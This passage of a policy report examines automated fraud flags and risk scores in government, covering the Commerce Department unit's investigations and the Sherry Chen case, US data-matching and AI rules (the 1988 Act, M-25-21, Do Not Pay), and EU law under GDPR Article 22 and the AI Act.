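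The two reports also differ on ethnic profiling. Whistleblowers told the Senate staff that the unit had searched for ethnic surnames, an allegation covered in Talking Points Memo's *New Minority Committee Report Details Rogue Police Force Investigating A Child*. The department's lawyers found no evidence of this, or that bias had motivated any particular case. But their review was too incomplete to rule out the surname searches, because they had not finished examining the unit's classified material, some agents had refused to speak to them, and the records were poor. They did find that agents had run names through classified databases without any written standards.

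The lawyers confirmed that the unit had searched for Mandarin words across the servers of at least four bureaus, with the last documented search in March 2018. The unit was looking for employees paid by Chinese government recruitment programmes. Some search terms were the names of those programmes. Others were ordinary words, including "thousand", which was part of one programme's name but was searched for by itself.

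The lawyers thought the searches did not in themselves violate federal guidance on profiling, since they targeted no particular employee. That is hard to accept when one search term was the Chinese word for "thousand". A scientist might use the word when writing to colleagues in Beijing about rainfall, and searching for it would flag hardly anyone who doesn't write Chinese. A fairness audit would have found this disparity at once, even though the search terms don't mention ancestry.

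Because agents chose the search terms and decided whom to pursue, their conduct is not evidence that automated risk scores are inaccurate or biased. But if an agency trained a model on such files and treated those 1,945 open cases as examples of real threats, the model would learn to repeat the unit's suspicions. Software might have been better in one respect, because a well-designed system would have logged every email search and the reason for it.

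The Department of Commerce suspended the unit's investigations in May 2021 and announced in September that it would close the unit. The lawyers recommended a separate insider-threat office that would analyse information but refer any investigation to others. They also wanted every old file to carry a warning that nobody should act against an employee on the unit's information without legal review and independent confirmation. The department promised to tell employees how to request their records, though many may never have known that the unit had a file on them.

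### Sherry Chen

Sherry Chen, a Chinese-born American hydrologist, forecast floods for the National Weather Service in Ohio. On a visit to China in 2012, she met a former classmate, by then a senior water official, who asked how the United States paid for dam repairs. Back at work, she looked for an answer, sent him links to public information and suggested he contact a colleague. She had also used a shared password to consult a restricted database of dams. The colleague reported her to security officials.

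Agents from the Commerce unit questioned Chen for seven hours. In a later lawsuit, she said they had denied her a lawyer, ignored evidence in her favour and made her write an incriminating statement (Axios, *Commerce unit went "rogue" with race-based investigations, Senate report says*). The agents referred the case to the FBI, which arrested her at her office in October 2014. Prosecutors dropped all charges the following March, a week before the trial. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Releases Fact Sheet Revealing Misconduct at the Commerce Department* states that officials had found insufficient evidence.

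The Weather Service dismissed her anyway in 2016, for much of the same conduct. She appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which had been unable to examine the evidence against Egan. Her dismissal rested on alleged misconduct rather than the loss of a clearance, so the board's judge could hear witnesses and decide whether the accusations were true. In April 2018 the judge ordered the department to reinstate her and called her the victim of a gross injustice. The department appealed and kept her out of her job.

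In November 2022, more than nine years after the interrogation, the government agreed to pay Chen $550,000, plus $1.25 million over ten years. If the department had revoked a clearance on the same evidence and dismissed her for lacking one, *Egan* would have prevented the judge from deciding whether she had done anything wrong.

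## US federal rules on data matching and high-impact AI

Two sets of rules cover most automated flags in US federal programmes. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 sets out what an agency must do before it acts on a data match. M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires safeguards for AI that agencies rely on in important decisions. The Act exempts background checks for security clearances and the memorandum exempts intelligence agencies, so neither gives much protection to employees flagged by an insider-threat programme. Benefit claimants have more protection, though a federal anti-fraud drive has recently loosened some controls on matching.

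### What the 1988 Act requires

In 1977 the federal welfare department compared the government's payroll with lists of families on welfare to find employees receiving benefits improperly. Other agencies ran similar matches. A decade later, Congress still didn't know how many there were, and it worried that people were losing benefits because of wrong data. Ortiz's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (2022), written for the Congressional Research Service, describes the law that resulted.

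The Act covers "matching programmes", in which a computer compares a set of federal records with other federal, state or local records to check who qualifies for a federal benefit or to recover money already paid. It also covers some comparisons of federal personnel and payroll records. It protects US citizens and permanent residents.

Before an agency stops, reduces or finally denies a payment because of a match, it must independently verify the information. The 1988 text listed what to check, where relevant: the amount of income or assets, whether the person could actually use the money, and when they had it. The agency must then tell the person what it found and allow 30 days to contest it, unless the benefit programme's own rules set a different period. A House committee explained in 1990 that there could be "no general presumption that information obtained from a computer is necessarily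 correct".

The same year, Congress let agencies' Data Integrity Boards waive verification if the data only identify the person and show how much another federal benefit pays them, and if the board is highly confident that the data are accurate. Each agency that takes part in matching has such a board, made up of senior officials, including its inspector general if it has one. The agency must still send the notice and let the person reply.

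The two agencies must also sign a matching agreement, which sets out the legal authority for the match, the records involved, the expected savings, and the procedures for notice and verification. The boards approve these agreements, which last 18 months and can be extended for one year. Agencies must make them available to the public and announce each matching programme in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 30 days before it starts.

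These controls are weaker than they appear. There is no central list of matching programmes. In October 2022 the Department of Education's website listed one, although the department had announced another that was due to run until the following March. Boards may rarely reject proposed agreements. The Treasury Department's *CMPPA Annual Report 2025* states that the department's board rejected none and granted every extension requested.

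### How the Act handles a mismatch

Suppose a woman with a disability loses her job at the end of January and starts receiving Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal benefit for people with little money who are old or disabled, in February. Her former employer reports $2,700 in wages for January to March. The Social Security Administration, which pays SSI, compares its records with a national wage database kept by another department, and the match flags her case. Dividing the wages evenly across the three months would give her $900 a month and make it look as if she had hidden $1,800 in February and March.

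The agency can't cut her benefit on that basis. The Social Security Administration's *Interface Operations and Related Issues* (1997), a staff manual still in use, tells officials to verify the data and give advance notice of any adverse action. An official would ask her about the wages and could check her pay records, which show that she earned all $2,700 in January. Her benefit would continue. If the records had shown $900 in February, the official would have to send her that finding and give her time to dispute it before reducing her payments.

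The Act rules out income averaging because it requires agencies to check when someone had the income. But it probably did not apply to the data matching by Michigan's unemployment agency, because the agency compared the state's own wage and benefit records.

Whether SSI data must be verified also depends on its source. According to the Social Security Administration, the Act's verification rule doesn't apply when the agency checks claims against its own earnings file. And when the departments that pay veterans', railway or civil service pensions report what they pay an SSI recipient, the computer can adjust the benefit and send the notice without any official checking the figure. This is reasonable because the department that made the payment should know the exact amount, but it would be much riskier for wages.

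### What the Act leaves out

Congress excluded many kinds of matching from the Act, including:

- tax administration, so the Act did not protect the taxpayers whom the IRS selected for audits
- background checks for security clearances, and foreign counterintelligence
- evidence-gathering by criminal investigators against a named person
- matches by inspectors general, the internal watchdogs that investigate fraud in federal agencies
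- research and statistics that don't affect decisions about individuals

The Act also mostly does not cover an agency comparing two of its own databases, unless the match is meant to support adverse action against federal employees. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Data Integration and Individual Rights* (2022) notes that data bought from a private company may also fall outside the Act. Even for some matches between agencies, it is unclear whether the Act applies. The Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that agencies disagreed about whether looking up one applicant at a time counted as a matching programme. The Office of Management and Budget said in 2017 that its guidance was clear enough and did not change it.

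The Act does not mention risk scores. If an agency combines its records with another department's and a model uses the combined data to compute a score for checking eligibility, combining the records is arguably a "computerized comparison" and the Act would apply. The Act probably doesn't apply if the model uses only the agency's own files, however much the score affects people.

Even where the Act applies, it is unclear what verifying a score would mean. An official can confirm that someone earned $900 in February, but not that they have a 70% probability of fraud. The most sensible reading is that the agency must find and check a specific fact before it acts, and can't use the score itself as the reason. That would protect claimants, because they could respond to that fact. But this protection depends on an interpretation that is missing from the budget office's guidance, which was written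 in 1989 for computer tapes.

### When M-25-21 applies

Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), comes closer to dealing with risk scores. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster but to apply extra safeguards to what it calls high-impact AI. Russell Vought directs the White House budget office, which sets management rules for the rest of the executive branch.

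AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights, safety or access to government services, among other things. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact when they meet the principal-basis test. The listed uses include detecting fraud in government services, deciding whether someone still qualifies for a benefit, setting benefit penalties and recommending discipline for federal employees. An agency can decide that a listed use isn't high-impact, but an official must put the reasons in writing and the agency must publish a summary.

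A system can be covered by the memorandum even if a human makes the final decision, but an agency could still argue that the system's output was not the "principal basis" for that decision. Suppose a model scores 10,000 applications for disaster aid. If software holds back payment on the 500 with the highest scores, the score is clearly the principal basis for the delay. If staff examine all 10,000 applications and the score only sets the order, the agency has a good argument that the memorandum doesn't apply. Many real systems fall between these cases, with a model choosing 500 files and an official deciding each one. The agency could say that the official relied on payslips and not on the score, even though nobody would have asked for the payslips without the score.

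The memorandum's definition of AI includes very simple trained models, such as the French family benefits score, but excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. None of its safeguards would therefore apply to a federal version of Michigan's fraud software or Australia's Robodebt. This is a serious gap, because those two systems accused or billed hundreds of thousands of people.

### The minimum practices

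Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to apply seven practices to high-impact AI:

1. Test the system before using it, in a way that reflects real conditions.
2. Write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.
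3. Keep monitoring the system for harm, including possible breaches of civil rights law.
4. Train the staff who use it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
7. Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate.

If a high-impact system doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it. However, the agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must review the waiver every year, report it to the budget office within 30 days, and normally publish a summary. Pilots are also exempt if they are small and short and the officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out of a pilot "when possible", but this will seldom be possible in a fraud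 check because fraudsters would opt out to avoid detection.

Intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices. The memorandum also excludes AI that is part of a national security system, a category that includes classified networks. It therefore doesn't cover most monitoring software in insider-threat programmes, even in departments that are not intelligence agencies.

Most agencies must also publish a list of their AI uses every year, though the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Vought notes that an Act of Congress requires the list, so it has a firmer basis than the minimum practices. A claimant can learn from the list that an agency uses AI to look for fraud, but not whether the AI flagged them.

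### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a Biden administration memorandum titled *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). M-24-10 had set stricter rules on notice and discrimination for AI that affects people's rights.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling someone that AI led to a decision against them | Required, with a contact and any right to appeal | Not required |
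| Telling people who use a service that it relies on AI | Required if it is likely to affect them | Not required, beyond the public inventory |
| Comparing performance across demographic groups | Required under real conditions | No specific test, but the impact assessment must cover civil rights |
| Checking for inputs that stand in for race, age and so on | Recommended | Not mentioned |
| Monitoring for discrimination | Separate duty | Part of general monitoring for unlawful effects |
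| If the agency can't reduce the risk of discrimination enough | Stop using the AI for decisions | Stop under a general rule on risks it can't mitigate |
| Consulting affected communities | Required | An option to give feedback, where appropriate |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |

The loss of individual notice matters most for fraud flags. The 2024 text gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example of a decision the agency had to disclose to the person affected. Under other laws, a claimant who loses a benefit today should still get a letter about the decision, but the letter need not mention that software was involved, and a claimant who doesn't know this can't ask how often the software is wrong.

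The fairness tests were also valuable. The Dutch student-grant formula and the American tax audits treated groups very differently without using ethnicity or race, and only a deliberate comparison of groups revealed this. An agency can satisfy M-25-21 without making such a comparison, although a careful one might do so anyway to show that it obeys civil rights law.

Vought says the new approach removes unnecessary bureaucracy while keeping strong safeguards for civil rights and privacy. This argument has some merit, since an agency that needs months of paperwork to introduce a better model will keep using a worse one in the meantime. But adding a sentence to a letter takes little work, and an agency needs to run a fairness test only when it introduces or changes a model and at intervals afterwards. The 2024 memorandum also made allowances for fraud detection. It didn't let people opt out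 of AI used solely for that purpose, and it let agencies consult a representative group instead of the people under investigation.

Agencies had to follow the older rules from 1 December 2024, so the duty to notify people had applied for only four months when Vought replaced those rules.

### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop, a news site about government technology, asked 28 agencies whether they had met the deadline for the minimum practices. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very uneven results.

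The Department of Veterans Affairs reported the most, filling in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses, many of them medical, and withdrawing four others or moving them back to development. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the requirements. Its new inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department's inventory listed no appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses.

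Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some systems. The Department of Energy did so for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did so for a records system. These changes look reasonable, because an AI office assistant's output is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. Still, they show how much depends on how each agency classifies its own systems.

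The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither posted an updated inventory nor replied by the time FedScoop published its article. Some of these departments investigate fraud or pay for large benefit programmes. Homeland Security had been working at reduced capacity during a partial government shutdown, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought this did not excuse the delay because agencies had known the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, noted that they had effectively had two years, because many of the practices came from the 2024 memorandum. Waivers were rare, and the only active one reported was for an Energy Department search tool that wasn't classed as high-impact.

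Without an inventory, outsiders cannot tell whether the agency ran the tests. The reporting gives no sign that the budget office forced any agency to switch off a system.

### The wider use of Do Not Pay

The federal government has been matching far more data. An executive order of March 2025 told agencies to make fuller use of Do Not Pay, the Treasury's data-matching service. By October 2026 it was open to 99% of federal programmes, up from about 4% a year earlier, according to *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026). In the 2026 fiscal year the Treasury compared 2.3 billion records with its databases, nearly four times as many as the year before. It also screened 1.1 billion payments worth about $3.7 trillion, and returned some 13,500 payments, worth $175 million, that would have gone to dead people.

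That is about one payment in 81,000. If the death records wrongly listed one living payee in 100,000 as dead, the screening would flag about 11,000 payments to living people, almost as many as the Treasury returned. The Treasury's announcement doesn't include the number of people who turned out to be alive.

The rate also rose sharply during the year. In July, *Treasury intercepts nearly $99M in federal payments to deceased individuals* (Altus, 2026) reported about 4,900 flagged payments out of 885 million. If both sets of figures are running totals, the Treasury flagged 5.5 payments per million up to July and about 40 per million afterwards. Better data or more mistaken matches could explain the increase.

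Supporters of wider matching have a strong case. Agencies attributed $766 billion of overpayments in fiscal years 2021 to 2024 to problems with data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026). For 73% of that sum, the agency could have consulted the right data but didn't. In *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, Weidinger (2026) also wants shared data to cover temporary programmes, noting that 36% of payments in a pandemic unemployment programme were improper. Matching can also keep honest people out of debt by finding overpayments early, as British ministers argued.

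The Congressional Research Service is more cautious about Do Not Pay, noting that a match doesn't prove someone is ineligible. The system itself doesn't stop payments, and an agency is supposed to investigate a match before stopping one. Some agencies that use the system say it hasn't reduced their improper payments, and it lacks much of the information they need. For example, no database records how many months a child lived with each parent.

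### The waiver of matching agreements

To speed up this expansion, the Treasury waived the matching agreements that the 1988 Act normally requires, as a 2019 law permits for Do Not Pay. *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-32, sets the conditions. *Waiver of Computer Matching Agreements for Do Not Pay* (Bureau of the Fiscal Service, 2025) puts the waiver in force from September 2025 to September 2029. The waiver applies only to checks before payment and any related recovery of money. It covers benefits, grants and many contracts, but not federal salaries.

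Under the waiver, agencies must still verify a match and hear the person's reply. When the Treasury added Social Security's file of names, birth dates and Social Security numbers in April 2026, it told agencies to verify matches independently and to let people contest them where the law requires, according to *Treasury Plugs SSA Data into Fraud-Busting Payment Shield* (2026). Agencies also still publish notices. NACo's *Treasury publishes new Do Not Pay matching program notice* reports that a single notice in May 2026 covered about 40 Treasury programmes.

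The main loss is regular outside review of each match. A data sharing agreement with the Treasury replaces the matching agreement and can run without the board approval and renewal that the Act would have required within 18 months. This may change little in practice, because the Treasury's board seldom refused anything. But the Treasury now both operates the system and reports to the budget office on how well it protects privacy, and the budget office wants the system used more.

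### The 2026 task force and the fraud centre

Executive Order 14395 created the task force on benefit fraud in March 2026, with the vice president as chair. Beyond data matching, the order gave member agencies 30 days to identify the payments most vulnerable to fraud and 90 days to submit plans for protecting them. It also calls for ways to withhold federal money from states with weak controls. The Congressional Research Service expects stronger checks before payment to reduce losses, but doubts that every state can afford them and thinks withholding money may lead to lawsuits. Some of the data sharing may also need new legislation.

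None of the order's nine priorities concerns people who are wrongly flagged. If a state could lose federal money for missing fraud but not for accusing innocent people, it has a reason to set low thresholds for flagging people.

In August 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) opened a National Fraud Detection Center, where prosecutors work with analysts from the FBI, IRS Criminal Investigation and twelve inspector general offices. Officials from several states also contribute. The department argues that each agency sees only its own programme, so a gang that defrauds five agencies may look unimportant to each one. The centre is meant to pursue the most harmful offenders, including groups overseas.

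The centre can probably avoid much of the 1988 Act by running its matches through inspectors general. That is less worrying if its leads go only to prosecutors, who have to prove a crime in court. If it also passes names to benefit offices, they might stop payments based on a match that nobody had to verify. However, M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when police or prosecutors rely on it to identify suspects or assess the risk individuals pose, so the centre should apply the minimum practices to any model it uses this way. The department hasn't described its models or published an error rate.

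### AI checks on food-stamp claims

States run the food-stamp programme, SNAP, and some have started using AI to find errors in its cases. They have a financial incentive to reduce errors. The federal government has always paid the full cost of the benefits, but under a 2025 law, states with payment error rates of 6% or more are due to start paying a share from October 2027. The share rises to 15% for the highest error rates. A state that issues $2 billion a year in benefits could save $300 million by cutting its error rate from 10% to just under 6%.

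The error rate counts both underpayments and overpayments, so software that spots a mistyped rent figure before a caseworker approves the claim can help both the state and the family. But it doesn't count wrongly rejected applications, so a state could improve its figures by flagging complicated households, demanding more documents and rejecting those that fail to send them in time. To detect this, the state would have to track how many flagged applicants it rejected over paperwork and how many of them later proved eligible.

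OMB memorandum M-25-21 covers AI used by federal agencies or on their behalf, which generally excludes a tool that a state chooses for itself. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 applies when a state checks claims against federal records, but not when a model uses only the state's own files. Food-stamp (SNAP) recipients are still entitled to notice and a hearing under the programme's rules and the Constitution.

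### Who can enforce the safeguards

| Safeguard | Where it comes from | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and a hearing about a lost benefit | Constitution and benefit laws | The person affected |
| Verifying a match before acting on it | 1988 Act | The person affected, within limits |
| Notice of a match and time to contest it | 1988 Act | The person affected, within limits |
| Matching agreements | 1988 Act, waived for much of Do Not Pay | Mainly agencies and Congress |
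| Public inventory of AI | Act of Congress and M-25-21 | Mainly the budget office and Congress |
| Testing, impact assessments and the duty to stop | M-25-21 | Agencies and the budget office |
| Notice that AI contributed to a decision | Nothing general since April 2025 | Nobody |

An ordinary benefit appeal is usually the most useful of these remedies. A claimant who shows that the wages in the match belonged to someone else should win, whichever rule the agency broke. People can also sue a federal agency for breaching the Privacy Act, which the 1988 Act amended, but they get damages only if the agency acted intentionally or wilfully. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) the Supreme Court limited those damages to financial loss, so a family might get no compensation for going hungry for a month before its back payments arrived.

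M-25-21 states that it creates no rights for the public. If an agency uses an untested fraud model, a claimant can't sue merely because the agency ignored the memorandum, and must rely on the chief AI officer or the budget office to intervene. A later budget director can withdraw any of its safeguards without a vote in Congress, as happened to an earlier duty to tell people that AI had flagged them.

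## European Union rules on automated decisions about individuals

Two European Union laws cover much of the automated flagging by benefit offices. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that software makes about people without real human involvement. The AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for AI that public authorities use to decide who gets a benefit, including tools that flag suspected fraud. An amendment in July 2026 postponed most of those duties until December 2027, and many existing systems have until August 2030 to comply.

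### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. Ending someone's benefit has a legal effect. A two-month hold on payments probably affects a poor family enough to count, but a letter asking for a payslip probably doesn't. The article covers fixed rules as well as trained models, so it would apply to a system like Michigan's, which imposed fraud penalties on people who didn't answer a form.

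Such a decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. A benefit office will usually need such a law, because it has no contract with claimants, and people who depend on its money cannot freely refuse consent. The GDPR does not exempt fraud detection, but its preamble lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the purposes for which a law may authorise these decisions.

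The authorising law must let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. It must also require steps to minimise errors and prevent discrimination. Decisions may not use sensitive data, which includes ethnicity and health but not nationality, except with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

### When a score counts as a decision

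The word "solely" seems to let officials avoid the rule simply by signing whatever the software recommends, but the Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and gives the scores to lenders. After a lender turned down a woman identified as OQ, she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and added that the lenders made the decisions.

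The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would have owed OQ no explanation because it didn't make the decision, and the bank couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how the score worked.

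The GDPR entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what this means in practice in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (February 2025), usually called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check suggested she couldn't afford it.

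The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company running an automated credit check must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her a complex formula is not enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

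### A fraud score that caseworkers nearly always follow

Suppose a benefit office's model flags 1,000 claims and caseworkers stop payment on 970 of them. The score appears to play the same determining role as SCHUFA's. The comparison is imperfect because one office both calculates the score and acts on it, so the Court's concern about a gap between two organisations doesn't arise. The office could also argue that its caseworkers agree with the model because the model is right.

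An office can use its model's error figures to check whether caseworkers really review the claims it flags. Suppose the model flags 1,000 claims and caseworkers stop payment on 970. If the model's precision is 25%, only 250 of the flagged claims are fraudulent, so caseworkers stopped at least 720 legitimate payments, which is hard to reconcile with a real review. The office could also hide the score from caseworkers in a random half of the files. If they stopped 40% of those payments and 97% of the others, the score changed the outcome in more than half of the cases where they saw it. The SCHUFA judgment sets no percentage for how heavily a decision must rely on a score, but a court would find such evidence useful.

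If Article 22 applies, the office needs a law that authorises the scoring, and it must explain the result to claimants who ask. It might write that two late income declarations and a recent change of address led to the flag, and that it wouldn't have flagged the claim if the declarations had been on time. This helps an honest claimant dispute the flag, but it also shows a fraudster what to avoid. A public agency can seldom claim a trade secret, but the GDPR lets national law restrict access where necessary to protect, among other things, social security or tax revenue. In the Austrian case the Court rejected a national rule that generally denied access to trade secrets, so a blanket exemption for fraud scores might fail too.

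It is less clear whether Article 22 applies when a score only selects people for a check. Dutch officials use software to settle low-risk tax returns and benefit applications automatically and to pick out the rest for manual review. After SCHUFA, ministers began to doubt that this was lawful. In 2024, the state's lawyers and the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gave them opposite advice. According to the law journal article *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, the authority advised in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) that Article 22 doesn't apply to such selection if five conditions are met.

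The Dutch government defended that advice in a letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025). It stressed that human involvement must be meaningful and accepted that a decision can count as automated even if a person takes the final step. But in an answer to MPs published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), it conceded that the norms for automated risk selection were not yet settled. The regulator's reading seems workable only if nothing happens to the claimant until an official has examined the file. The childcare benefits system suspended payments as soon as its model selected an application, so in those cases software alone had made a significant decision.

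### Which benefit systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on high-risk systems. These include AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them (European Union, 2024). Such uses are listed because people who receive these benefits typically depend on them and are vulnerable in relation to the authorities (European Union, *Recital 58*).

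One example in the European Commission's *Essential Services* closely resembles the Dutch childcare model. Software flags applications that may contain errors or fraud, and a case handler then takes over. The Commission classes this as high-risk because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. An agency that has a person make the decision might therefore avoid Article 22, but it would still fall under the AI Act. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard draws the same conclusion from draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026. The guidelines won't be binding even when final, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

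Minor tools are exempt, such as software that translates an application or summarises medical reports for a case handler who then checks them. This exemption doesn't cover fraud scores, because the Act excludes from it any system that profiles people.

### What agencies will have to do

The Act divides responsibility between the supplier of a system and the body that uses it. An agency that builds its own model has both sets of duties. The supplier must use suitable training data, look for bias, document the system and test its accuracy. For benefit systems, the supplier checks its own compliance. The table covers the duties that matter most to a claimant.

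| Duty | What the agency must do | What it need not provide |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Assign people with the training, competence and authority to reject the system's output | Proof that they catch its errors |
| Notice | Tell people that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them | Word that the system flagged them, or why |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Before first use, describe who may be affected, the risks, the oversight and how to complain | Approval from anyone outside the agency |
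| Registration | Enter its use of the system in a public EU database, with a summary of the assessment | Error rates |
| Explanation | On request, explain the system's role in a harmful decision and the main elements of that decision | Evidence on how often the system is wrong |

The AI Act's right to an explanation goes further than the GDPR in that it applies even when a human really made the decision. The Act's oversight duty protects people less than it appears to. It requires suppliers to design systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, but in the experiments on human review, professionals accepted wrong advice even when they could see the correct answer.

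The European Union's 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lets an agency reuse parts of its GDPR privacy assessment when it assesses effects on fundamental rights, and the EU's AI Office will supply a questionnaire. The amendment also widened permission to use sensitive data to look for bias, which previously only suppliers of high-risk systems had. Since 27 July 2026, agencies that use those systems have had it too, as have suppliers and users of other AI.

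That permission could help an agency find the kind of disparity that emerged in the Dutch student-grant checks, but the amendment does not require agencies to look for one. It also forbids passing the sensitive data to other parties, so an agency might have to give an outside auditor totals instead of individual records.

### What the Act leaves out or shields

The AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, as the industry group Leaseurope notes. The exception appears only in the entry on credit scoring and doesn't extend to public benefits. If a bank's fraud-detection software wrongly freezes a pensioner's account, the Act's high-risk duties don't apply, though Article 22 of the GDPR may still protect her.

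The AI Act defines AI by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. Income averaging and Michigan's fraud rules would almost certainly fall outside this definition, and the Dutch student-grant formula probably would too. The Commission's 2025 guidance suggests that some uses of logistic regression also fall outside it, so France's family benefits agency might argue that its published score isn't AI. That argument looks weak for a model trained on 12,000 files to predict individual overpayments, but a court may have to settle the question.

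**Tax administration.** The Act's high-risk list doesn't include choosing whom to audit for unpaid tax. The list does include law enforcement, but the preamble excludes tax authorities' administrative work from that category. A European version of the American tax-audit model could therefore escape most of the duties, even with large racial disparities. The duties depend on a system's purpose, so a tax authority that pays childcare benefit has to comply when it scores benefit applications.

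Under the EU AI Act, police and border agencies register their high-risk systems in a section of the EU database that the public can't see. If a benefit office passes its suspicions to the police, the public may be able to read about the office's system but not the one the police use. The Act's list of high-risk systems also includes software that monitors workers' behaviour, which could cover an insider-threat programme in an ordinary ministry. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for defence or national security.

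The Act has also banned some uses outright since February 2025, including social scoring and the prediction of individual crime (European Commission, *AI Act*). The ban on crime prediction covers only predictions based solely on profiling or personality. Most benefit-fraud scores will probably remain legal, but Commission guidance classes a score as social scoring if it relies on facts with no apparent relevance to fraud, such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse.

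### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation attributes their delay to missing technical standards and to countries that were slow to set up supervisory authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

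| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and the right to meaningful information | Applies |
| Bans on social scoring and some crime prediction | Apply since 2 February 2025 |
| Permission to use sensitive data for bias checks | Applies in its wider form since 27 July 2026 |
| Suppliers' duties on data, testing and design | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Agencies' duties on oversight, notice and fundamental rights | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
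| Registration and the right to an explanation | Not expressly postponed, but tied to high-risk status |
| High-risk duties for public systems in use before 2 December 2027 | Due by 2 August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly |

The amendment didn't postpone the AI Act's provisions on registration and the right to an explanation, so they formally started to apply in August 2026. But both apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that make a benefit system high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A claimant who demands an explanation under the Act today will probably fail and would do better to use the GDPR.

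The original Act already gave existing systems a later deadline, but the postponement gives agencies 16 more months to qualify for it. An agency that starts using a fraud model on 1 December 2027 can wait until August 2030 to comply, while one that starts a day later must comply at once. It is also unclear whether retraining a model on new data changes its design significantly. If it doesn't, an agency could retrain its model every year and keep the later deadline.

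### Whether these rules would have prevented the scandals

The Commission argues that earlier laws gave some protection but not enough against the particular problems of AI. The Dutch childcare model is the best evidence for this. Under the AI Act, the tax authority would have had to check its training data for bias and consider which groups the model might harm, and either step should have exposed the citizenship factor. Officials who weren't told why an application had scored highly could hardly have met the oversight standard. Parents would have had a right to learn the main elements of the decision, which the authority consistently refused to explain. Journalists and MPs could have learned from the registration years earlier that the model existed.

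Sceptics can answer that Europe already had rules against automated decisions. A 1995 EU directive contained a right much like Article 22, and the GDPR applied during the last part of the Dutch scandal, yet the regulator did not issue its first fine until December 2021. The AI Act again relies on agencies to assess themselves, and officials like those who misled Australia's Cabinet about Robodebt could also file a false assessment. Some of the worst Dutch decisions did not involve the model, so even perfect compliance with the AI Act would not have prevented the investigation of all Ghanaian applicants or the demands for full repayment over small mistakes.

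The sceptics seem right about the repayments, and the Commission seems right about the secrecy. If parents and courts had known about the model earlier, they could have challenged it while it was still in use, much as campaigners did with SyRI once they knew agencies were using it.

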